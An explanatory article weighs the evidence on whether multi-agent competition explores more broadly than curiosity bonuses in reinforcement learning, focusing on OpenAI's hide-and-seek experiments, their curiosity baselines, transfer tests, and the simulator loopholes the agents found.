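# Does multi-agent competition explore more broadly than single-agent curiosity? The evidence from reinforcement learning

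## Competition, curiosity and what it means to explore broadly

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Two kinds of methods encourage the program to try more than the first thing that works. One gives it a bonus for encountering something new, which researchers call curiosity or intrinsic motivation. The other places it among rivals that learn at the same time, so whatever it has learned may stop working. Some researchers hold that competition is the better way to drive exploration. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) makes a well-known version of this claim, based on a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The claim is hard to judge without specifying what "explores more" means, since the phrase can refer to at least three different things.

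In reinforcement learning, a learning program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a maze, a video game or a simulated physics world. At each step the agent receives an observation of the current situation, or state, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that maps situations to actions, and is now usually a neural network. The environment then returns a new observation and a single number, the reward. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the aim as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, often with later rewards discounted. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 received after 15 steps counts for about 0.86.

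An agent can only learn from rewards it has come across. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) points out that where nearly every action earns something, the agent can find rewards by mostly taking the best action it knows and occasionally taking a random one. This fails when rewards are sparse. If a reward requires one exact sequence of 20 moves with four options at each, random play will find it about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested an easier case, a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 at the far end and none elsewhere. An agent trained on that reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. The difficulty of finding such rewards is called the exploration problem. Exploring also involves a tradeoff, because looking for something better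 takes steps the agent could have used to collect rewards it already knows how to get.

### Curiosity: paying the agent for novelty

Curiosity methods add a second reward, which the agent computes for itself, to whatever the task provides. The simplest version counts. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces the first such bonus to work by Richard Sutton in 1991, and a standard form today is

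bonus(s) = β / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s and β sets how much novelty weighs against the task. With β = 1, the first visit to a state pays 1, the 100th pays 0.1 and the 10,000th pays 0.01. One step into an unvisited state is then worth about a hundred more visits to a state the agent has seen 10,000 times. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, set β to 0.05 in their experiments, which brings the three values down to roughly 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005.

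The bonus uses a square root because the agent's uncertainty about what a state offers shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the two decline at the same rate. A bonus of β/N would fall faster, to 0.0001 by the 10,000th visit at β = 1. Bellemare and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that an agent with any bonus bounded by β/N explores too little to guarantee near-optimal learning.

Raw counts don't help much when the agent sees images, because almost no frame recurs exactly and nearly every count stays at zero or one. *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) compressed each state into a short code and counted the codes, so that similar states were counted together. Bellemare and colleagues instead trained a model to estimate how probable each frame is, and inferred a "pseudo-count" from how much one more sighting of a frame raised its probability. They tested this on *Montezuma's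 Revenge*, an Atari game where rewards are so rare that most earlier agents scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, their agent consistently got through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

Random network distillation (RND) uses prediction error instead of counts as a rough measure of novelty. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes training one neural network to reproduce the output of another, whose random weights are frozen, on every observation the agent meets. The error, which serves as the bonus, is small on observations like those the trained network has seen and large on unfamiliar ones. With no game reward, agents trained on this bonus consistently found more than half the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one run found 21.

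The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) rewards an agent when it predicts the consequences of its actions poorly. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained one network to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. This task requires the network to encode what the agent's actions affect, but not irrelevant details such as leaves moving in the wind. A second network predicts the encoding of the next observation, and the bonus is proportional to the squared error of that prediction.

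All of these methods share a weakness known as the noisy TV problem. If part of an environment is random, no amount of experience makes it predictable, so an agent rewarded for prediction error can collect reward there forever. For example, suppose surprise is scored as the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. An agent with a perfect model of a fair coin still receives log 2, about 0.69, on every toss, no matter how many it has seen.

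In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by putting a television in the nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some runs settled on the goal if left long enough. One of the two curiosity methods they tried used the same kind of encoding as ICM, which was supposed to filter out irrelevant noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this filter is vulnerable when the agent can change the channel itself. A plausible reason is that the agent's action then causes the change, so the encoding may retain it.

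RND was meant to avoid this trap, since the frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, so there is nothing random to predict. It seems to succeed only partly, at best. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a maze test in which the agent carried the television with it and could watch at any time, and RND gave its highest bonuses for watching. Each burst of static is a new image that the second network was not trained on. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls robust exploration with such noise an open problem. It proposes rewarding improvement in prediction, which pure noise never produces.

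This kind of noise matters for any comparison of the two approaches. Pathak and colleagues list other agents, along with shadows and distracting objects, among the things whose motion is hard to predict. An opponent that keeps learning never becomes fully predictable. A curiosity-trained agent in a multi-agent environment may therefore spend its time on the other agents much as it would on the television, and a poor result there would be weak evidence of how it explores alone.

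### Competition: exploring by following the reward

Self-play means training an agent against current or past copies of itself or, in a wider sense, against groups of distinct agents that learn alongside it. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only in the narrower sense.

The argument that self-play is a way of exploring comes from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind position paper. It begins with a solitary game on a Go board, in which one player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

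Player one finds a winning strategy and keeps using it. Player two then learns a counter, so player one's strategy earns less reward and an alternative that used to be worse becomes better. Player one switches to that alternative simply by following reward, and so enters situations it previously had no reason to enter. Player two then faces the same problem. Leibo and colleagues call each such shift in value a challenge, and a sequence of challenges that the learners create for one another an autocurriculum. They call the whole process "exploration by exploitation". It uses no novelty bonus, and the agent never has to trade reward for information.

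Competition and curiosity have more in common than their advocates tend to suggest, since both reduce the reward for the agent's current behaviour. A count bonus shrinks for every state the agent revisits, whether or not that state is useful. In self-play, the rival adapts to strategies that were winning, so only those become less rewarding. One would therefore expect curiosity to spread an agent across the environment and competition to push it further in directions that could help it win. The paper's definition of an innovation as an addition of "new robust and repeatable problem solving abilities" fits that reading, because it concerns skills rather than how much of the environment agents see.

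The argument also doesn't guarantee that the sequence will keep producing new challenges. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this themselves, using rock-paper-scissors as an example. Suppose player one starts with rock and player two with paper. Player one switches to scissors, player two to rock, player one to paper, player two to scissors, player one to rock and player two to paper. After six switches, each a sensible response to the last, both players are back where they began, having used only three strategies. The details of execution may differ in each cycle, but the underlying challenges repeat. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) formally states self-play's hidden assumption that a new version which beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions, which is false in cyclic games.

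Forgetting can produce the same loop in games that are not cyclic by nature. If an agent forgets how to beat a strategy, that strategy can come back and win again. The usual remedy is to train against a large and varied stock of old versions of the agent as well as the latest one. Leibo and colleagues think self-play does seem to keep producing new ideas in games with an enormous range of strategies, such as Go and chess. They also mention Malthusian reinforcement learning, in which successful populations grow and crowd one another, as an extension beyond two players. But they answer "Perhaps not" when they ask whether autocurricula will generate enough diversity in general.

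The paper reports no experiment of its own. It relies on earlier successes in games and analogies with biological and cultural evolution, which make the mechanism believable but don't show that it beats a novelty bonus at anything. Showing that requires a baseline, meaning an alternative method to compare against, which here is a curiosity-trained agent in the same environment. The comparison should also account for confounds, which are other differences between the two sides that could explain the outcome. The amount of experience is one that is easy to overlook. When Burda and colleagues trained a curiosity-driven agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with 2,048 parallel copies of the game instead of 128, it got through much more of the game for the same number of learning updates and discovered 11 levels, although the curiosity reward was unchanged. Several agents in one arena can likewise collect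 several times the experience of one agent, and a comparison that ignores this may credit competition with the effect of extra data.

### Three things "more broadly" can mean

The most literal sense of broad exploration is state coverage, or how much of the set of reachable situations an agent visits. One measure is the number of rooms visited in *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) uses a finer measure for simulated walking robots. It runs 48 sampled behaviours for a fixed time, lays a grid over the floor and reports the fraction of cells the robot entered. The researcher chooses the grid and its borders, which in this case enclose the area that later tasks would need. Position is also only part of the state. An agent can stand beside a wall 10,000 times without trying the one movement that would carry it through, and a map of visited cells would not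 show that the movement was never tried.

High coverage is not always worth having. *Behavioral Exploration* (2025) argues that uniform coverage may be infeasible or extremely wasteful in large environments. It instead directs the agent towards the range of behaviour found in a set of demonstrations.

Skill diversity is the number of distinct, repeatable behaviours that an agent or a population learns. Aubret and colleagues treat the search for skills as its own exploration problem, over behaviours rather than states. Some papers conflate skill diversity with state coverage. *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (2025) counts the unique coordinates that an agent's skills reach in a maze and treats a higher count as greater skill diversity. This may be harmless when a skill amounts to a direction of travel.

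*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) compared four intrinsic rewards in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds with sparse rewards. One of them, a count bonus, explored best when the agent received a compact description of the grid, but did much worse when it received colour images. DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need"), the method built for skill diversity, did not promote exploration.

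DIAYN assigns the agent a skill number at the start of each episode and rewards it according to how confidently a second network identifies that number from the agent's state. With four equally likely skills, the maximum reward is log 4, about 1.39 per step. Four skills that each walk to a different corner and stay there will earn that maximum on almost every step, even though they leave most of the grid unvisited. Kayal and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the reward favouring distinguishable behaviours over visiting states evenly, and partly to the difficulty of learning the skills.

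The remaining sense is the discovery of environment exploits, or loopholes, which are behaviours that benefit from an unintended feature of the rules or the simulator. This sense matters to anyone who wants to find an environment's flaws before relying on it. Coverage helps only indirectly, because a loophole may depend on a rare action in an ordinary state.

Discovery is ambiguous here too, because an agent can find a loophole without continuing to use it. A novelty bonus may lead an agent through a loophole once and then fade, leaving no lasting behaviour. Burda and colleagues saw something similar with ordinary objects in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Agents trained on the RND bonus alone interacted with objects that earned points, but had no incentive to continue once the interactions became repetitive. A competitive agent that gains an edge from a loophole has an incentive to repeat it, at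 least until its rival finds a counter. Competition could therefore look better at finding loopholes when it is only better at keeping them in use, unless the experimenter also searches the curious agent's training history.

An environment exploit also differs from an opponent exploit, which wins by using a particular opponent's weakness while the environment works as intended. If a goalkeeper always dives left, shooting to the other side is an opponent exploit, whereas relying on a goal line that fails to register the ball is an environment exploit. Replacing the opponent is a reasonable first test because it usually removes the opponent's weakness but leaves any fault in the environment. The test isn't conclusive, as some environment exploits may work only against certain opponents. Self-play produces opponent exploits by design, since each round of training rewards whatever beats the current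 opponent. A long list of surprising winning strategies is therefore weak evidence of environment exploits until someone separates the two kinds.

Suppose two agents train for the same time in a world of 100 cells. Agent A visits 90 cells and learns one repeatable skill, walking along corridors. Agent B visits 25 cells and learns four repeatable skills: blocking a door, carrying a box, climbing a ramp, and slipping through a wall at a corner where the simulator handles collisions badly.

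| Measure (invented figures) | Agent A | Agent B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| State coverage | 90 of 100 cells | 25 of 100 cells | A |
| Skill diversity | 1 skill | 4 skills | B |
| Environment exploits in use | 0 | 1 | B |

A covers more than three times as much as B, but B learns four times as many skills. B also leads on exploits here, though having more skills doesn't guarantee that. If A's single skill were a way of walking that used one simulator fault to gain speed and another to pass through doors, A would lead two to one on exploits and still trail on skills. If B's door-blocking won only because the opponent never tried the other entrance, it would add to B's wins but not to its exploit score, because it would exploit the opponent rather than a fault in the simulated world.

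## Hide-and-seek agents compared with curiosity-trained agents

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI directly compared competition with curiosity in their hide-and-seek experiments. They write in their abstract that competition "may scale better with increasing environment complexity" than methods such as intrinsic motivation, and that it leads to skills far more relevant to humans. To support this, they measured how much curiosity-trained agents moved themselves and the objects around them. They also compared agents that had first played hide-and-seek with agents that had first trained on curiosity, using five new tasks. Neither experiment measured state coverage, and both support the claim about scaling less strongly than its wording suggests.

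### The game

A team of one to three hiders plays against a team of one to three seekers in a simulated physics world with three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and walls and rooms whose layout changes from game to game. Agents move by applying a force to themselves, and they can also turn and grab, drag, or lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents see what is in front of them and in their line of sight, and a ring of sensors measures the distance to nearby surfaces.

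A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the objects. Nobody earns anything during this period. On each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if no seeker can see any hider and −1 otherwise. Seekers receive the opposite. Agents also lose points for straying too far outside the play area. Handling boxes or ramps earns no reward in itself, so an agent gains from it only if it helps the agent hide or seek.

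Baker and colleagues trained the agents by self-play and identified six stages of strategy: running and chasing, building shelters out of boxes, climbing into the shelters with ramps, keeping the ramps away from the seekers, riding on top of boxes, and locking the boxes so that the seekers cannot ride them. The agents reached the fourth stage after 132.3 million games, or about 31.7 billion steps. OpenAI's *emergent tool use*, the company's own account of the work, adds that batch size, the amount of experience in each learning update, mattered a great deal. With batch sizes of 8,000 and 16,000, the agents never reached the fourth stage in the games allotted.

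### Counting states in a physics world

For the comparison, Baker and colleagues replaced the hide-and-seek reward with a count-based bonus. Positions and speeds in a physics simulator vary continuously, so the program has to group similar states before it can count them. It does this in five steps:

1. It sorts each number in the state description, such as a box's horizontal position, into one of 30 bins.
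2. A fixed random table converts each bin number into a code of 16 digits, each between 0 and 9.
3. The program joins the codes that describe one object end to end. A box described by two coordinates gets 32 digits.
4. It pools all objects of the same type by keeping the largest digit in each place. If codes were only three digits long, two boxes coded 7-2-5 and 3-9-4 would pool to 7-9-5.
5. It joins the pooled codes for the different types of object, looks up how often that combined code has occurred, and pays a bonus of 0.1/√N, where N is the count.

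Because of the pooling, swapping two boxes does not produce a new state, and the same procedure works for three boxes or nine. Training ran many copies of the simulation in parallel. They shared one random table, but each kept its own counts, so a state already visited in one copy could still earn the full bonus in another.

The researcher still has to choose at the start which numbers go into the description. Baker and colleagues tried three descriptions. The smallest contained only the boxes' two-dimensional positions, with a single agent in the world. The next added the boxes' rotation and velocity, again with a single agent. The largest contained everything a hide-and-seek agent observes, with one to three agents. They also trained one to three agents with random network distillation (RND) on the full observation, since RND is meant to cope with large observations. They ran each of the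 four variants with three different random seeds and continued each run until the movement statistics levelled off.

Agents that counted only box positions moved the most, learning to navigate and regularly pushing boxes. When agents counted more detailed descriptions of the state, both they and the boxes moved less, especially the boxes. With the full observation, RND did slightly better than counting. OpenAI describes the curiosity-trained agents as moving objects "in a seemingly undirected fashion", whereas hide-and-seek agents built shelters.

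A simple calculation with the bins may explain why movement fell. The table below simplifies the world to one box and one agent, and leaves out the random codes and the pooling.

| What the description contains | Numbers in the description | Possible cells |
|---|---|---|
| Box position | 2 | 900 |
| Box position, one angle of rotation, velocity in two directions | 5 | 24.3 million |
| All of these and the agent's position | 7 | 21.9 billion |

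Each additional number multiplies the cell count by 30. With seven numbers, there are already about two-thirds as many cells as steps the hide-and-seek agents took to reach their fourth stage. A full observation contains many more than seven numbers, because the distance sensors alone supply a long list of readings.

With this many cells, almost every state is new, so different actions earn similar bonuses. Suppose an agent that counts only box positions stands still for 100 steps in a previously unvisited cell. It earns 0.1 × (1 + 1/√2 + ... + 1/√100), or about 1.9. If it spends those steps pushing the box into 100 unvisited cells, it earns 10. If the description also includes the agent's own heading, speed and distance readings, turning on the spot changes all of these, so 100 steps of turning may also earn close to 10. Pushing a box is harder to learn than turning and no longer earns more.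 Baker and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the pattern they found.

### What the movement figures support

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they use movement as a stand-in for meaningful interaction with the environment. It is a rough stand-in, partly because one variant was rewarded for putting boxes in new positions and so would naturally move them. That variant ranked first on box movement, which mainly confirms that its bonus worked. The other variants earned their bonuses partly for changes in rotation, speed or viewpoint, which the movement measures largely don't capture.

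Movement is also a poor measure of skill. A hider may need to drag a box only a short distance to block a doorway, and locking the box there adds no movement. An agent that pushes the same box across the floor for no purpose gets a higher score. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem, noting that absolute movement does not show which way the agents went.

A more basic problem is that the movement comparison has no curve for hide-and-seek. For the curiosity agents, Baker and colleagues plotted the net movement of boxes and the greatest movement of agents. For hide-and-seek they plotted other statistics, including the furthest that any single box or ramp moved and how many objects were locked. Readers therefore cannot use the curves to tell whether the competitive agents moved objects more than the best of the curiosity agents did. The contrast between shelter-building and undirected pushing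 comes from watching the agents. It looks real, but it is evidence about the kind of skills they learned, not how broadly they explored.

The experiment enlarged the description of the world but left the world's objects and physics much the same, so it shows only that counting works less well when the researcher counts more things. To show that competition scales better, one would need to enlarge the environment in steps, train both kinds of agent at each size and compare how quickly their performance falls. Baker and colleagues have no such series for hide-and-seek.

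Several other differences between the hide-and-seek and curiosity setups make it harder to tell what caused the result. In hide-and-seek, agents and objects started at random places throughout the play area, while the curiosity agents and their objects started in only a quarter of it. Baker and colleagues restricted the starting area to leave the curiosity agents something to discover, because random placement over the whole area would have given them new box positions without any effort. The restriction probably helped the curiosity agents, but it also affects how far anything can move. In a square room with sides of 10 metres, an agent that starts at the centre of one corner quarter can end up as far as 10.6 metres away, compared with at most 7.1 metres for an agent that starts in the middle of the room.

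The number of agents changed too. Experiments with the two smaller descriptions used one agent, while those with the full observation used one to three. The last drop in movement could therefore come from the larger description, the extra agents or both. Extra agents are a plausible cause, since they can hold a curious agent's attention much as a noisy television does. A fairer test would have varied the description while keeping the number of agents fixed.

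The curiosity runs also kept the training settings chosen for hide-and-seek. Unlike a hide-and-seek reward, a novelty bonus arrives on nearly every step and fades with repetition, so it may well work best with other settings, such as a different discount on later rewards. It is unclear how much tuning would have helped. Tuning might not have fixed the problems with counting visits over the full observation, where the number of cells is the more obvious problem.

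Low movement may even have coincided with high state coverage. An agent that turns on the spot can pass through thousands of distinct cells under the full description while the boxes stay where they are. That agent may be exploring well in the literal sense. Baker and colleagues would reasonably reply that nobody wants this kind of coverage, but that reply changes the claim from "competition explores more" to "competition explores things that people care about more". Testing the second claim requires a measure of what people care about.

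Baker and colleagues have a good argument for that second version. Their best curiosity agent moved boxes because a person had decided in advance that box positions were the interesting part of the environment. In a more complicated environment, nobody may know which variables to pick. Self-play didn't require this choice, since the hide-and-seek agents received the full observation and still learned to use boxes and ramps. RND was the obvious way for a curiosity agent to avoid the choice too, but it brought only a small improvement here.

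Competition still needs human judgement, however. Someone had to invent a game in which shelters are useful, make the boxes lockable and give the hiders time to build. *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) describes finding the conditions that produce interesting skills as "often a time-consuming and laborious process". Ingmar Kanitscheider was one of the hide-and-seek researchers, so this presumably reflects experience. Competition shifts some of the human work from describing the state, which counting requires, to designing the game. The two kinds of work are not equivalent, because the game's designers did not have to list the strategies they hoped for, and OpenAI says it did not know the environment supported some of the ones that appeared.

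### The five transfer tests

Because movement is hard to interpret, Baker and colleagues also tested agents on five tasks that use the same kinds of objects, observations and actions as hide-and-seek. They compared agents trained on hide-and-seek, agents trained on count-based curiosity and agents with no earlier training. If competition had taught more useful skills, the hide-and-seek agents should have learned the tasks faster or ended with better scores.

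| Test | What the agent has to do | How hide-and-seek pretraining did |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide left or right behind a wall, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based pretraining |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms without doors | Slightly better than both alternatives |
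| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked places | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter of boxes around a fixed cylinder | Same final reward as an untrained start, but slightly slower to reach it |

Four of these are reinforcement learning tasks, for which the researchers reset the final layer of the pretrained agent's network and continued training the rest. Sequential lock depends heavily on memory. Four boxes can be locked in 24 orders, but an agent that remembers which attempts failed needs at most ten attempts. It tries up to four boxes to find the first in the sequence, then up to three, two and one to find the others. An agent without that memory may keep trying the same wrong box.

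In object counting, by contrast, the agent stays in one place, its network no longer changes, and the researchers train only a small classifier to read the answer from the network's memory. The test therefore measures whether earlier training taught the network to keep track of things it can no longer see. If each box is equally likely to go either way, always answering "three on each side" is correct 20 times in 64, or about 31% of the time. Curiosity pretraining did slightly better than hide-and-seek pretraining, even though hide-and-seek seems like good practice for this task, since opponents keep disappearing behind walls.

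The shelter construction result is harder to reconcile with the claim about skills. Hide-and-seek agents spend much of their training building shelters, yet they learned this task slightly more slowly than agents with no prior training. OpenAI accepts that the hide-and-seek agents can move objects precisely but cannot apply that skill in another setting after a little further training. It also says that pretraining did not drastically improve performance or learning time even on the tests where it helped.

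Baker and colleagues suggest that the network does not represent the skills separately from the circumstances in which the agents learned them. On this view, the three successes came from reusing general features, such as ways of representing the positions of objects, rather than whole skills. That seems plausible, though the tests cannot confirm it. It also limits what the tests can show about exploration, because an agent could have discovered many behaviours and still do badly on all five tasks if its network stored them in a form that is hard to reuse.

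They also tested copies of the hide-and-seek agent saved at different stages of strategy. Performance on the navigation tests, which require memory, improved as training went on. Performance on the two building tests was unrelated to the stage, and object counting improved and worsened during training. If each new stage had added building skills that the agent could use elsewhere, later copies should have done better on the building tests.

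The choice of tasks may partly explain even hide-and-seek's three narrow wins. Two of them involve locking boxes, which hide-and-seek rewards indirectly because the other team cannot move a locked box. A bonus for new box positions gives an agent no such reason to lock boxes, and a locked box cannot reach a new position. Some of the advantage could therefore come from practice with locking. There were also few runs, with three for most tests and six for construction from blueprint, where results varied more. Baker and colleagues call the differences slight, so it seems safest to treat hide-and-seek and count-based pretraining as roughly equal on these tasks.

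### Later versions of hide-and-seek

Several groups have since rebuilt or reused the game. *SRL* (2023), which describes a system for reinforcement learning on more than ten thousand processor cores, reports that the first four stages appeared again in the same order. This supports the original finding that competition produces the sequence. *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) trains hiders on levels of increasing difficulty. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) uses a small version with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. A search found no re-implementation that trained the players on curiosity and compared them with self-play.

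The closest later experiment combined the two approaches. Kanitscheider and Edwards kept competition between the players but added a "teacher", a separate learning program that chose where the boxes and the ramp started. The teacher earned a curiosity-type reward based on the players. Two hiders and two seekers played in a square area with 9-metre sides and a room in one corner. The original area had 6-metre sides, so the new one was 2.25 times as large. The researchers expected the larger area to slow learning, because agents have to discover by chance that skills such as climbing with a ramp help them.

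They tried three rewards for the teacher, each a different sign that the players still had something to learn:

- *Value prediction error* uses the network with which each player predicts its future reward. The teacher earns more when that prediction is further from an estimate made with the rewards that followed.
- *Value disagreement* uses two such prediction networks, which start from different random weights and learn from the same data. The teacher earns half the difference between their predictions.
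- *Policy disagreement* uses a second network that learns to imitate the player. The teacher earns more when the imitator would act differently.

The researchers tracked skills by measuring how far the ramp moved. Movement during the game indicates that seekers are using the ramp, and movement during the preparation phase indicates that hiders are taking it away. Movement is easier to interpret here than in the curiosity comparison because the measure covers one object at a particular time, and the researchers had seen which behaviour went with it.

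| How the boxes and ramp were placed | Runs in which seekers used the ramp | Runs in which hiders defended the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 25% |
| Teacher paid for policy disagreement | 60% | 36% |
| Teacher paid for value disagreement | 100% | 89% |
| Teacher paid for value prediction error | 100% | 100% |

Each condition had at least eight runs, so 25% may mean only two runs out of eight. The gap between 25% and the result for either value-based reward is still large. Kanitscheider and Edwards suggest that values are the better signal because a new skill changes the expected reward in most situations, while it changes the players' actions only at a few decisive moments, such as when someone picks up the ramp.

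This experiment bears on the claim about scaling, although it was not designed to test it. With random placement, competition alone failed to reach the fourth stage in three-quarters of the runs. The experiment compares teachers rather than sizes of play area, so it cannot show how much of the failure came from the additional space. But it suggests a gap in the idea of exploration by exploitation. Once a seeker has climbed into a shelter, competition rewards it for doing so again and rewards the hiders for responding. Competition does much less to bring about the first climb. The larger the space, the less likely a seeker is to drag the ramp to the right wall by accident, and until that happens it has no reward to learn from. Starting the ramp and boxes in more informative places made such accidents more common.

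Kanitscheider and Edwards also tested the teachers with a single agent, in a maze of 20 rooms without doors. The agent earned a reward for being near a particular box. Unless it started in the same room as the box, it had to use a ramp to climb a wall and then balance along the tops of the walls. When the researchers placed everything at random, about 7% of mazes were easy, 7% required the climb and 86% were impossible. Agents learned the climb better with a teacher rewarded for value disagreement or policy disagreement than with random placement. The teacher rewarded for value prediction error, which had done best in hide-and-seek, did worse than random placement in the maze.

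A variation on the maze supports one explanation, a form of the noisy TV problem. In each episode, a virtual coin toss decided whether the agent received double the normal reward or nothing. If the normal reward is 10, the best possible prediction is still 10, but the outcome is always 0 or 20, so the error stays at 10 however much the agent learns. The teacher rewarded for prediction error then chose only easy mazes, where the agent spent longest beside the box and the unpredictable reward was therefore largest. The coin toss affected the teacher rewarded for value disagreement much less, because two networks that have both learned to predict 10 do not disagree, even though neither can predict the coin. The ranking of curiosity rewards can therefore reverse from one environment to another, which is a reason for caution about judging curiosity as a whole from counting and RND in one playground.

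The maze also shows that an agent can learn to climb with a ramp without any opponent. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports the same result in the hide-and-seek world. One seeker was placed outside a room containing a hider that never moved, and was rewarded for using the ramp to get in. The training method starts with easy versions of a task and generates slight variations of each one the agent masters, so the set of tasks gradually expands towards the hard ones. After 25 million steps, the seeker succeeded in 99.7% of attempts, averaged over three runs.

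Success averaged 15.3% with starting positions drawn uniformly at random. AMIGo, in which a second program sets increasingly difficult goals, reached 40.8%, but its runs varied widely, with a reported spread of 29.2 percentage points. Starting near the goal and working backwards reached 76.7%. None of these is a count-based or RND baseline, so the results do not show how a novelty bonus would have done on the same task.

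Those 25 million steps aren't fairly comparable with the 31.7 billion that hide-and-seek took to reach ramp defence, because Chen and colleagues trained one skill against a motionless hider in a room that was already built. The self-play agents had to learn to build shelters first and then respond to one another. Most importantly, Chen and colleagues knew from the earlier work that ramp use was possible and designed the task around it. Their result shows that an agent can learn the skill without a rival once someone has identified it. In the original experiment, nobody had to specify ramp use in advance, which remains the better argument for competition as a way of discovering behaviour.

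## The loopholes that hide-and-seek agents found

The hide-and-seek agents also used their simulated world in ways that Baker and colleagues had not planned. OpenAI presented four of these as surprising behaviours in short clips, and Packt Hub, a technology news site, described each one. Seekers rode on boxes, hiders ran away with a box, hiders pushed ramps out of the play area, and seekers used ramps to launch themselves into the air. These cases show that competing agents can find loopholes, but not that they find more than curious agents do, because Baker and colleagues reported no count of loopholes for their curiosity runs.

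### How the loopholes worked

Box surfing is the best known of the four. By the fourth stage of the game, hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them. Seekers could not move the locked ramps, but they could still climb them. They learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, step from the ramp onto the box, grip the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* explains that the boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, and that a seeker on top of one can look over walls as it moves.

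Riding works because the simulator moves an agent by applying a force to its body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. A real person has to push against something. Someone who stands on a crate and tries to walk it across the floor pushes the crate backwards exactly as hard as they push themselves forwards, so the two forces cancel and the crate goes nowhere. In the simulator, the forward force has no backward counterpart. If the agent has mass m, the box has mass M and the grip holds them together, a force F accelerates both at

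a = F / (m + M) − μg

where μ is the friction between box and floor and g is gravity. The box moves whenever F is large enough to overcome friction. For the person on the crate, F drops out of the equation altogether.

Hiders also exploited a loophole in the game's rules rather than its physics. In rare cases, they learned to take a box, use it as a shield and keep running. A team that stays hidden for the whole seeking phase collects 144 points per hider, wherever it is, and the researchers had not yet set a penalty for leaving the play area. Adding that penalty removed the incentive.

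Hiders removed ramps by exploiting contact physics, the part of a simulator that stops solid objects from passing through each other. In *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, Benson describes the hiders pushing ramps through the outside walls at certain angles. Simulators calculate motion in short time steps, and many let solid objects overlap slightly before pushing them apart. If an agent forces the corner of a ramp far enough into a wall, the correction can push the ramp out on the far side. This is a common fault and may well be what happened here.

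Hiders can defend against ramps by locking them or by exploiting a fault in the simulator to move them outside the walls. Moving them works better because seekers can still climb a locked ramp, which is how box surfing begins. With the ramps outside the walls, seekers can neither climb into a shelter nor get onto a box.

Seekers also found that they could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Tech Monitor (2019) adds that this gave them a bird's-eye view of the hiders. The extra height presumably came from the way the simulator resolved the collision.

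Baker and colleagues also tried a version of the game in which the hiders had food to guard. The hiders learned to protect both the food and themselves by trapping the seekers. The agents had similar tools in both versions, so this shows how much their discoveries depend on what the game rewards.

### Which of them are environment exploits

| Behaviour | What it relied on | Classification |
|---|---|---|
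| Box surfing | Agents can propel themselves while off the ground | Environment exploit |
| Running away with a box | No penalty for leaving the play area | Environment exploit, through the rules |
| Removing ramps | Faulty contact between ramps and walls | Environment exploit, through the physics |
| Launching from a ramp | Upward speed from a collision | Environment exploit, probably through the physics |
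| Trapping the seekers | Objects that block movement | Legitimate strategy, probably unforeseen |
| Locking boxes to stop surfing | The locking rule | Legitimate strategy, developed in response to an exploit |

Box surfing is the hardest loophole to classify, and writers have described it in different ways. Quanta Magazine describes it as a more innovative use of tools than the programmers had imagined. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists "surfing" on boxes among the ways simulated robots exploit bugs to move in physically impossible ways. DeepMind also counts exploiting simulator bugs as a class of specification gaming, which means meeting an objective's literal terms without achieving what its designer wanted. Its example is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its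 legs together and slid along the ground.

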